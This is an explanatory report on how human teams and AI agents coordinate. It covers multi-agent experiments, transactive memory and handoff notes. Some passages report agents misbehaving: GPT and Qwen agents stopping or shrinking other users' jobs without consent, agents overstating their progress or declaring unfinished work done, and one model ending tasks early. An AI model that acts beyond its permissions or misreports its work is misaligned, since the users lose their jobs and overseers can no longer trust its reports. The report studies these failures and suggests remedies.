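The table gives results for two models when the separate agents could message one another. For the budget and the release, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient moved to make room got a new one.

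| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent met the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. But the request was in that agent's context window when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, because the agent often acted before the message arrived. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the senders made a presentation and went ahead without waiting for acceptance.

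Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages prevented many of these failures. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with software that did this, Opus 5 met the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. Adding notes on individual items and acknowledgements from their owners raised the figure to 79%, though the two results' margins of error overlapped. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference.

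There were other problems besides late messages. As the number of researchers sharing the budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient and still didn't book the appointment. After the experimenters told every agent to book a same-day visit and to act on news from any caller, the separate agents did better than the single one, with success rates of 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.

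Messages between agents did not always help, either. In the clinic, Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of cases when its agents had shared patient notes alone, but in 70% when they could also message one another. A well-kept shared record may therefore be more useful than an extra communication channel.

These results only partly apply to human teams. The users were simulated, so nobody could phone a colleague when an agent cancelled their job. They also had separate goals, whereas the data team wants both the invoices and the new format, and disagrees mainly about timing. The scores measured what the group achieved, not whether an agent kept users' secrets, and keeping secrets may be harder for a single agent that receives everyone's messages. The finding about unread messages is the easiest to apply. Whichever design the data team chooses, its agent could be required to read every new message from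 the team before restarting the conversion.

### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Separate agents can fail even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others.

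With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most about 5 with the two least capable ones. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave on another.

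Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists first studied it in people who witness an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. The link between the behaviours and the gap was weaker in the news task.

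Giving the agents a group chat, having them review one another's work and telling each one that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program.

Every member of these teams was a copy of one Claude model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about human teams with agents. The data team had a similar problem, though, when four people each assumed that the engineer had told the agent about the postponement. If every member had their own agent, each agent might likewise treat Friday's invoices as another agent's job. The team could make one person responsible for checking that the invoices will go out, and let that person's agent pause any other agent's work. Giving that agent the safety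 lead's full powers would be riskier, because it could then rewrite the invoicing program without the specialist's knowledge.

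## How does a team keep track of who knows what when an agent is a member?

If the data team makes one person responsible for Friday's invoices, the other members and the agent have to know who that person is. Nobody has to know everything their colleagues know, as long as they can find the right person to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two co-authors described this arrangement in 1985 to explain how people in close relationships remember things. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015) gives the example of a couple in which one partner is good at remembering directions and the other at remembering phone numbers. Each can rely on the other's memory if they both know who remembers what.

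Wegner and colleagues called this a transactive memory system, which is a team's division of knowledge among its members, together with their knowledge of who knows what. Wegner later compared linking people's memories with linking computers into a network, and named three processes that make it work:

- **Directory updating:** members learn who knows what. When the support specialist takes over the invoicing program, the others take note.
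- **Information allocation:** members pass new information to the person who should remember it. If the program's supplier writes to the analyst by mistake, the analyst forwards the message to the specialist.
- **Retrieval coordination:** members use what they know about one another to find information. An engineer who wants to know which formats the program can read asks the specialist.

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that such a system is more than a shared understanding of who knows what, though it is often described that way. Members also have to know different things, whereas a shared mental model consists of similar knowledge. They have to use that understanding of who knows what, and by talking they can produce knowledge that none of them had, as the specialist and the engineer did when they learned on Tuesday's call that Friday's invoices were under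 threat.

### How do researchers measure it?

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. People who had trained in groups kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

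Familiar partners might do better for many reasons, so the researchers also analysed videotapes of the groups. They concluded that training together had helped mainly by developing transactive memory. They did not test what each person knew about the others, but inferred it from three signs:

- **Specialisation:** members know different parts of the task.
- **Credibility:** members rely on one another's knowledge.
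- **Coordination:** members combine their knowledge smoothly.

Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, turned these signs into a 15-statement questionnaire and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students working as consultants, and 27 teams from technology companies. The version for couples asks people how far they agree with each statement, and agreeing with "When my partner provides information, I want to double-check it for myself" lowers the score.

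Lewis and Herndon warn that the three signs mean little separately. A team may coordinate well simply because it has a detailed plan or a strict hierarchy. This is a particular risk with an agent, which could make coordination look excellent by carrying out every order promptly, even if nobody knew who understood the invoices.

The statement about double-checking fits agents badly too. Constantly wanting to check a human colleague's work may show distrust of their expertise, but checking is sensible with an agent that sometimes exaggerates what it has done. The questionnaire also records beliefs, which may be wrong. If all five people trusted the analyst's knowledge of the invoicing program, the team's credibility score would rise even if that knowledge was a year old.

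### The agent as a member and as a directory

An agent can hold knowledge itself, such as which records it has converted, and it can point people to a colleague who knows what they need. The three processes work differently in these two roles.

| Process | Agent as a member | Agent as a directory |
|---|---|---|
| Directory updating | People learn which tasks the agent does well | The agent records that the specialist has taken over the invoicing program |
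| Information allocation | The engineer gives the agent the list of closed accounts to keep | The agent forwards the supplier's message to the specialist |
| Retrieval coordination | The specialist asks the agent how many records are in the old format | The engineer asks who knows about invoices, and the agent names the specialist |

People find it hard to judge an agent's expertise because its abilities are uneven. An engineer who writes good conversion programs can probably also estimate how long a conversion will take. An agent might write an excellent program but estimate the time poorly, so its success at one task is weaker evidence of its ability at another. People also misjudge what human partners know. Lewis and Herndon cite an experiment by Hollingshead and Fraidin in which people inferred this from gender stereotypes. An agent's fluent writing may mislead people in a similar way.

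A new model version can make what people have learned about the agent obsolete. The nearest human evidence is a 2007 laboratory study by Lewis and colleagues, in which groups lost one member and received another. Groups that had developed a transactive memory system tended to keep using the old division of knowledge, and so did worse on an assembly task. When the experimenters coached groups to think about what their members now knew, the problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had not changed. A team could do something similar by giving the agent familiar tasks for half an hour after each model update. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

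An agent may also answer a question it should pass on. A colleague who knows nothing about invoices will usually suggest asking the specialist. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. One complained that "it always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". If the engineer asks such a system whether the invoicing program can read the new format, they may get a plausible guess and never ask the specialist.

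Meske and colleagues also found that people's knowledge of the AI lasted from one chat to the next, but the AI's knowledge of their background did not. Information allocation relies on the member who receives a fact to keep it for the others, so it is unreliable with an AI that has no saved record.

### When the directory is out of date

Suppose the data team's agent has a list of whom to ask about each program. It names the analyst for the invoicing program, but the support specialist took over that program in January. On Monday, before converting the real records, the agent follows the list and asks the analyst whether the invoicing program can read the new format. The analyst says yes, remembering that the team planned to install a new invoicing program in February. The specialist knows that the installation has been delayed until March, but nobody asks. The agent starts the conversion,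 and its log now contains a colleague's confirmation that the conversion is safe.

The team would have been better off without a list, because the agent might then have asked all five people, and the specialist would have corrected the analyst. An entry is most dangerous when it names someone who used to know the answer and still feels able to give one. An entry naming someone who had left the company would have done less harm, because the lack of a reply would have revealed the problem.

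A human team has some protection against this because several members each keep a directory. The analyst could have noticed that the question should go to the specialist. The agent can make the analyst more likely to notice by first asking, "Do you still look after the invoicing program?" It would also help to date each entry and to require anyone who hands over a program to update the list.

An agent could instead build the directory from traces of people's work, such as who last changed a program. But if an engineer has an agent write the changes and submits them without reading them closely, the directory will list the engineer as the person who knows that code best. A colleague who asks the engineer about it may get an answer the engineer has just got from the agent.

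*Hivemind* (2026) proposes that each person's agent collect traces of what that person knows, such as the reasons for a decision or the lessons of a failure, and exchange them with other people's agents on the user's behalf. This could help people who don't know that a colleague has the answer. But the paper doesn't test this, and people who never interact may receive the knowledge without learning whom to ask when it is incomplete.

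### Do people stop asking one another?

Surveys suggest that people now ask AI some of the questions they used to ask colleagues. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a global survey in which 74% of regular AI users said they now asked a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a survey of 1,068 Australian employees in the first half of 2026, in which 42% still went first to a manager or colleague.

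People who ask a colleague a question also learn something about what that colleague knows. If they ask less often, their directories of who knows what may slowly become less accurate. But these surveys don't show whether people consult one another less overall. Someone might send ten simple questions to a chatbot and use the time saved to discuss a difficult one with the specialist.

*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point, from a field experiment with 316 employees of a European technology services firm. The researchers randomly chose which of 42 teams received an AI assistant that could search the company's own information. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* gives the average changes after three months.

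| Change per employee | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues they shared knowledge with | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Colleagues they collaborated with | +7.8 | +1.1 |

People with the assistant approached more colleagues and were approached more often. Technical specialists gained more as sources of knowledge than sales staff did. Büchsenschuss and colleagues expected AI to have these effects because it frees time for collaboration and makes people more useful to consult.

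Teams were randomly assigned to receive the assistant, so this is much stronger evidence than a survey of people who chose to use AI. But the number of connections doesn't show whether questions reached the person who knew most. An employee could talk to five more colleagues and still have a poor idea of what they know. The assistant also had access to the firm's customer histories and past communications, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot without that information.

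*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 152 software professionals who all used AI. Those who said they knew which tasks to give the AI, and where their own expertise exceeded the AI's, also reported consulting colleagues more often. The link was modest. People one standard deviation higher on the first measure were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the second. People who consulted colleagues more also tended to report less knowledge trapped in one person or subgroup.

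The data were all questionnaire answers from one point in time, so the consultation may have come first, with members of a talkative team learning from one another how to use AI well. Two of the scales had only three questions each, and the answers within each scale were not very consistent. The indirect path from discerning AI use through consultation to less fragmented knowledge was also not statistically significant. The survey is therefore weak evidence that AI helps people find expertise, though it does not support the idea that careful users stop talking to colleagues.

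AI may also make expertise harder to see. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble were randomly assigned to work on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, and people who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their professional background. This is good for the product, but colleagues learn about one another's expertise partly by seeing their work. If the engineer and the support specialist both submit polished plans that cover databases and invoices equally well, a new colleague cannot tell from the plans whom to ask about either. The experiment did not measure whether people became worse at recognising expertise.

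The effects might also change with time. *AI-human learning systems* (Anderson, Figge and Lewis, 2025) simulated how individual, shared and AI knowledge could develop over five years. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business, describes a typical run. AI at first raised the simulated team's productivity to 12.5 times its starting level, but productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was three times the starting level. As members became more specialised, they had more trouble explaining their work to one another, and the team forgot shared knowledge faster than it gained it.

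The large numbers here depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast. In the simulation, forgetting overtook learning after only five weeks, yet employees in the field experiment were sharing knowledge with more colleagues after three months. The two results don't strictly conflict, since people can talk more while understanding less. But three months is too short to rule out a later decline, and a follow-up after a year or two would be more useful than another survey.

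None of these studies tested whether people could correctly name who knew what. An experimenter could ask each member of the data team whom they would consult on ten matters, then give everyone a short test on those matters and compare the results. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a registered plan for an experiment, would at least measure behaviour instead of using questionnaires. The experiment would use the platform's logs to count the consultations that workers start and record whether each came before or after the worker had drafted their own part.

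Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses working with an earlier AI agent in a simulation. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) reports that teams that used the AI as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already among the better teams. Another source of expertise may therefore help most in teams whose members already know how to use each other's expertise.

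### Is an agent a partner or only a store?

Wegner's theory has always included external stores such as notebooks and files. People remember where a fact is written instead of the fact itself, and a 2011 study by Sparrow and colleagues found that they treat search engines the same way. On this view, an agent is an unusually convenient external store, and only the five people belong to the transactive memory system.

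Meske and colleagues' interviews give some support to this view. Interviewees described the AI as an assistant or service provider that reacted only to what they gave it. It never came to them unprompted, as a colleague with relevant expertise might. Because the AI also kept no lasting record of what each person knew, Meske and colleagues conclude that it lacks the directory that human members have.

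One argument for calling an agent a partner is that people may treat it as one. Akgun and Toker describe a framework by Hopf and colleagues in which people include an intelligent agent in their transactive memory once it has shown enough mastery of a task, especially a complex one. Unlike a file, an agent can also notice that a message concerns the specialist and forward it, or combine two people's facts into a warning that neither would have written. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, leading models usually elicited a deciding fact from a teammate who had not thought it important.

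The interviews describe chatbots that people opened, questioned and closed. These chatbots lacked memory and initiative partly because of how they were designed. A team can give an agent a saved list of who knows what and set the agent to run whenever a message arrives. Giving an agent responsibility for an area of knowledge is harder. The specialist will keep checking when the new invoicing program is due because colleagues will come to them if the date is wrong, but an agent will keep checking only while someone maintains its access, instructions and records. *Teamwork makes the dream work* (Rubin, 2025) treats it as an open question whether teams of people and AI can develop transactive memory at all.

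An experiment could make the dispute more concrete. The data team could put the agent in charge of knowing which programs can read which format, and tell it in one session that the new invoicing program is late. A week later, in a new session, someone could propose a date for the final switch without mentioning invoices. An agent acting as a partner would object or ask the specialist for the latest date, while one acting only as a store would do nothing with the fact until somebody asked. Repeating the test after the agent's model changes would show whether the team could still rely on it.

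Until someone runs such tests, a team can decide for each directory entry whether to list the agent as the source. The data team can reasonably list the agent for the progress of the conversion, because the agent can count the records again each time. The entry for the invoicing program should name the specialist, because the agent has only what somebody last told it about the program. The agent should refer people to the specialist too.

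## How can half-finished work pass between people and agents?

Knowing whom to ask doesn't help much if that person is away. Suppose the engineer falls ill on Wednesday evening, when 800 customer records are still in the new format, and a developer from another team has to finish the job before Friday. The developer needs a handoff, the transfer of unfinished work and responsibility for it from one person or agent to another. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* defines a hand-off between health professionals as a transfer of both information and accountability. Either the information or the accountability can fail to transfer even when the other does. For example, the developer might read an excellent summary and still assume that the agent is going to fix the 800 records.

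### What does each receiver lack?

| Handoff | Database example | What the receiver usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | The engineer gives the agent the job on Monday | Reasons, unwritten rules, and knowledge of who else the work affects |
| Agent to the person who assigned the work | The agent returns the job to the engineer on Wednesday | What changed in the meantime, and often a clear memory of the original request |
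| Agent to someone new | The developer takes over on Thursday | The goal and its history, as well as the current state |
| One agent session to the next | A new session continues the job | Whatever the earlier session did not save, especially the reasons for its choices |

Even the person who assigned the work can need help returning to it. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) give an example in *Omo*. Someone asks an agent to keep the line breaks in a worksheet, both in the preview and in the exported PDF, and leaves for a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview. To notice this, the person has to remember having asked for both. Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite a 2009 study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions, in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute and usually had to search for the context of their task first. Resuming is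 harder with an agent, because the work changes while the person is away.

They propose giving each project a fixed place, such as a room in the game Minecraft, but have not yet tested whether this helps other people. They plan a test that is useful in itself, in which a return to a project counts as successful only if the person can state the original goal, explain what changed and give a sensible next instruction.

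A new agent session can inspect the files but may be misled by them. VentureBeat describes two failures that Anthropic found in long projects. In one, a new session had to guess what the previous one had been doing. In the other, a new session saw that much of the work existed and declared the whole job finished. Anthropic's solution was to have each session make limited progress and leave a structured update. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) adds that a session can see what earlier work contains but not why it is organised that way, and recommends saving a few lines of reasons per session. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied also lost the reasons behind agent-written code when one member passed it to another.

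### What should a handoff note contain?

The agent could leave the new developer this note:

```
Reverse conversion is almost finished. A few records with old
address fields still need fixing. See the log for details.
Next: finish the remaining records, then do the switch.
```

The developer has no way of knowing that "a few records" means 800 customers, or that Friday is the deadline. The last line comes from Monday's plan. A developer who was not on Tuesday's call might follow it and switch the company's other programs to the new format just before the invoice run. A better note would be:

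```
HANDOFF: customer records, Wednesday 11 March, 18:00
From: agent     To: developer (the engineer is ill)

GOAL: every customer gets an invoice on Friday. The invoicing
  program can read only the old format.
DONE AND CHECKED: 41,200 of 42,000 records are back in the old
  format, according to a count at 17:40. No job is running.
NOT DONE: 800 records are still in the new format. My program
  failed twice on their old address fields.
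ASSUMED, NOT CHECKED: the last backup before the conversion
  contains these 800 records. Nobody has run the invoicing
  program on a restored record.
DECIDED: the move waits until the week of 16 March, because the
  new invoicing program is late. Do not start the final switch.
OPEN: restore the 800 from the backup, or correct them by hand?
  The team lead decides by noon on Thursday.
HARD TO UNDO: restoring from the backup would erase any changes
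  to those 800 records since Monday.
RESPONSIBLE: the developer, after confirming this note. Until
  then, the team lead. Ask the support specialist about invoices.
```

Separating checked facts from assumptions shows the developer where to look first. The failed attempts can save someone from repeating them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar package when an agent hands a problem to a person: the original goal word for word, the progress so far including failures, the reason for stopping, the saved state of the work, and next steps labeled as suggestions. Copying the original goal prevents an agent from quietly changing it. Here, the engineer originally asked for the records to be moved to the new format, but the team has since changed the plan, so the note also has to include that change.

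### Evidence from hospitals

The best evidence that better handoffs prevent harm comes from medicine. When a shift ends, a doctor passes patients to a colleague who may never have met those patients. Amy Starmer and colleagues developed a handoff routine called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points so the sender can correct any misunderstanding.

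*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a test in nine North American hospitals that train pediatricians. The researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the handoff program over the next six, and measured again for another six, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched the records for suspected errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

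| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, around two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the routine, so other improvements could have contributed. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, as you would expect if better handoffs were the cause.

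Read-backs became more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. The programme also included workshops, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and posters, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from read-backs. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) later found that eight of nine measures of handoff quality were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

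In Clark and Brennan's terms, a read-back supplies the acceptance that completes a contribution. It may be weaker evidence of understanding when the receiver is an agent, because a language model can restate a note fluently and later act against it. A better test would be a question whose answer is not in the note, such as "What will you do if the team lead hasn't replied by noon?" Doctors also share years of training, so they can convey a lot with a word such as "unstable". They get better at handovers with practice, whereas an agent does not improve unless someone changes its instructions or its model.

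Software often leaves out the read-back when the receiver is a person. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes customer-service products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that give an employee the conversation so far or a summary of it. None of the three examples includes a check that the employee has understood. An agent could easily ask the new developer to restate the deadline and the open decision before handing over the job. This would be irritating for every small task, so a team might reserve it for work that is hard to undo.

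### How long does it take to regain awareness?

People who supervise automation can fall "out of the loop", meaning they no longer follow the work closely enough to step in. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) explains that automation takes over routine work but leaves people responsible for noticing and fixing problems, and that long periods of reliable operation make them less watchful.

The most thorough measurements of how people take back control come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers, counting the time from the car's request until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases that it discusses, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual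 studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a warning based on the average would come too late for them.

Drivers can also act before they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. Real cars may give far less warning. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

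These times don't apply directly to office work, where people rarely have to act within seconds. A driver can also look up and see the road, while the new developer has to query a database and read a log. But in both settings, people can act before they understand the situation. The developer can stop the agent with one key, but may still need an hour to find out whether stopping it was wise.

People's ability to take over an agent's work depends partly on what they watched while it ran. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), participants looked at the running app in 83% of their exchanges with a coding agent, compared with 47% of their exchanges with non-agent AI. When using the agent, they checked the code itself less often. They would probably notice a broken page but would have more to learn if they had to repair the program themselves.

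### What does it cost to continue another agent's work?

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work an agent repeats when it takes over from another. They interrupted an agent on 75 software repairs, at up to three points in each, such as after the first failed test and the next edit. This produced 181 half-finished jobs. A second agent continued each job from the same files, with four different amounts of information about the earlier work. The table gives the median number of actions and tool results the second agent needed, followed by the share of jobs it solved.

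| Information received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99; 46.4% | 49; 42.5% | 175; 34.3% |
| Full log | 41; 52.5% | 21; 49.2% | 73; 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53; 51.4% | 33; 44.2% | 123; 43.6% |
| Note with fixed fields | 55; 50.8% | 39; 43.6% | 125; 44.8% |

Giving the agent any account of the earlier work saved a lot of effort. It had less effect on success, where the gains from the two kinds of note were statistically significant only for Devstral. The full log saved the most steps, but the agent's first prompt was about nine times as long with the log as with a note.

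In 61 of the 181 jobs, the first agent had already fixed the bug when the researchers interrupted it, so the second agent only had to leave the fix intact. Devstral ended with a working fix in 77.0% of these cases when given only the files, and in 98.4% when given a summary. An agent that cannot tell a job is finished may therefore damage it.

KC and Budathoki used fairly small open models and did not count the resources used to write the notes. Still, agents in other kinds of work also repeat themselves when they lose track of earlier progress. In *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), agents that operated ordinary computer programs made 23.8% more calls to the model when the researchers hid the agents' progress records.

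A full log does not always help. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through software repairs, either from a cheaper, weaker model to a stronger one or the reverse. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models the combined run recovered, where 0% equals the weaker model working alone and 100% equals the stronger model working alone.

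| Switch | Full log | Summary by the first model | Edited files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 79% | 72% | 53% |

Stronger models taking over from weaker ones did better without the earlier model's log, while weaker models taking over from stronger ones did worse without it. For Claude, continuing from the weaker model's full log cost $1.61 per task and solved 69.2% of tasks. Discarding the weaker model's work and starting again with the stronger model would have cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, and solved 79.2%.

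KC and Budathoki's agents may have benefited more from full logs because their instructions described the log as another agent's history and told them to verify it. Ganz and colleagues gave the stronger model the full log without telling it that the model had changed, so it may have treated the weaker model's mistakes as its own conclusions. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The kind of task also matters. On hard questions that required searching the web, a stronger GPT model with the full log recovered 95.8% of the gap, perhaps because a page that the weaker model had found was just as useful to the stronger one.

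### Does the writer know what to include?

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, used a task much like the data team's to test notes. An agent moved database tables one at a time, discovered a setting it had to keep using, started a long job and stopped. When it resumed, it had to give the job's ID, the number of tables it had moved, the next table and the setting. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent got all four right.

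| Information on resuming | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note with contents the agent chose | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Note written from a list of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Waiting for the migration job to finish" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 17 of the 19 failures with a self-chosen note and 200 tables, the only thing missing was the number of tables moved, which the agent could easily have worked out at the time but could not recover later. The test used one small model on an artificial task, and Hunt and colleagues work for a company that builds such a system. A stronger model might choose better what to include. But a checklist takes almost no effort to add, and the data team could use the headings of the longer note above.

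Using a note can take more text than rereading the history. With 200 tables, writing the checklist note and resuming from it used slightly more text in total than resuming once from the full history. A note saves text when several people or sessions read it.

### Why is a log not a handoff?

A log records what happened in a session, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that it does not give the outcome. The new developer cannot learn from the agent's log which error messages still matter, that the team lead has to make a decision by noon, or who is now responsible. The log also looks the same whether or not anyone has agreed to take over.

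The log is still worth keeping as evidence. In one of KC and Budathoki's repairs, only the agent with the full log succeeded. In another, the note with fixed fields didn't make clear whether the tests had passed, and the agent that relied on it failed. Agents' notes can also be wrong, like their other reports. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 real jobs that agents had delegated to other agents. Three had failed, but the board listed all three as done. The receiver can use the log to check such claims.

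*ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate records: a log as evidence, a list of decisions that holds lasting knowledge and the reasons for it, and a list of remaining tasks. A new agent starts with a short handoff file and looks up parts of the log only when it needs them.

### When should an agent stop and hand over?

A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, suggests that a late handoff can be hard to repair. In August 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 647 customer-service workers (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). A random group of 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests by chat, and took over from it when necessary. The researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that other workers had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from the matched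 ones.

| Reason for the takeover | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who returned with the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (not significant at the 5% level) | −0.52 |
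| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Takeovers prompted by frustration tended to come late in the chat. After these takeovers, workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and searched less actively for a solution. Wang and colleagues think these workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of handing over late. The software selected chats in which the customer had become frustrated, while the matched chats included many in which the customer stayed calm. Ratings were also much lower when nobody took over, so some customers may have disliked talking to the agent. Taking over earlier could plausibly help, but Wang and colleagues did not randomly vary the timing.

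*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that the system start the handoff itself, before a frustrated user has to demand one, and explain why. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists three conditions for stopping: the agent has stopped making progress, it is too uncertain, or the task is beyond its abilities. A team would also want the agent to stop when it needs a decision it has no authority to make, and before a step that is hard to undo if that step rests on something nobody has checked.

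Handing over too readily can also cause problems. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm. An agent can also stop for reasons unrelated to the work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of its context window. In response, Anthropic had the software start the agent with a fresh context, though it warns that such fixes can become outdated as models improve.

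In the database example, the agent should hand over on Wednesday evening, after its second failure on the old address fields. The team lead then has until noon on Thursday to choose between the backup and manual corrections. If the agent kept trying until 11:55, the team lead would have five minutes to decide. While the agent waits, it can do work that is useful either way, such as checking that the backup contains the 800 records.

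The agent also needs a plan in case nobody responds. Hunt and colleagues warn that if an agent stops working without reporting back, its task can stay marked "in progress" indefinitely while the requester keeps waiting. The same could happen if the new developer never opens the note. The data team could have the software alert the team lead if the developer has not confirmed the handoff by a set time, such as 9:00 on Thursday.
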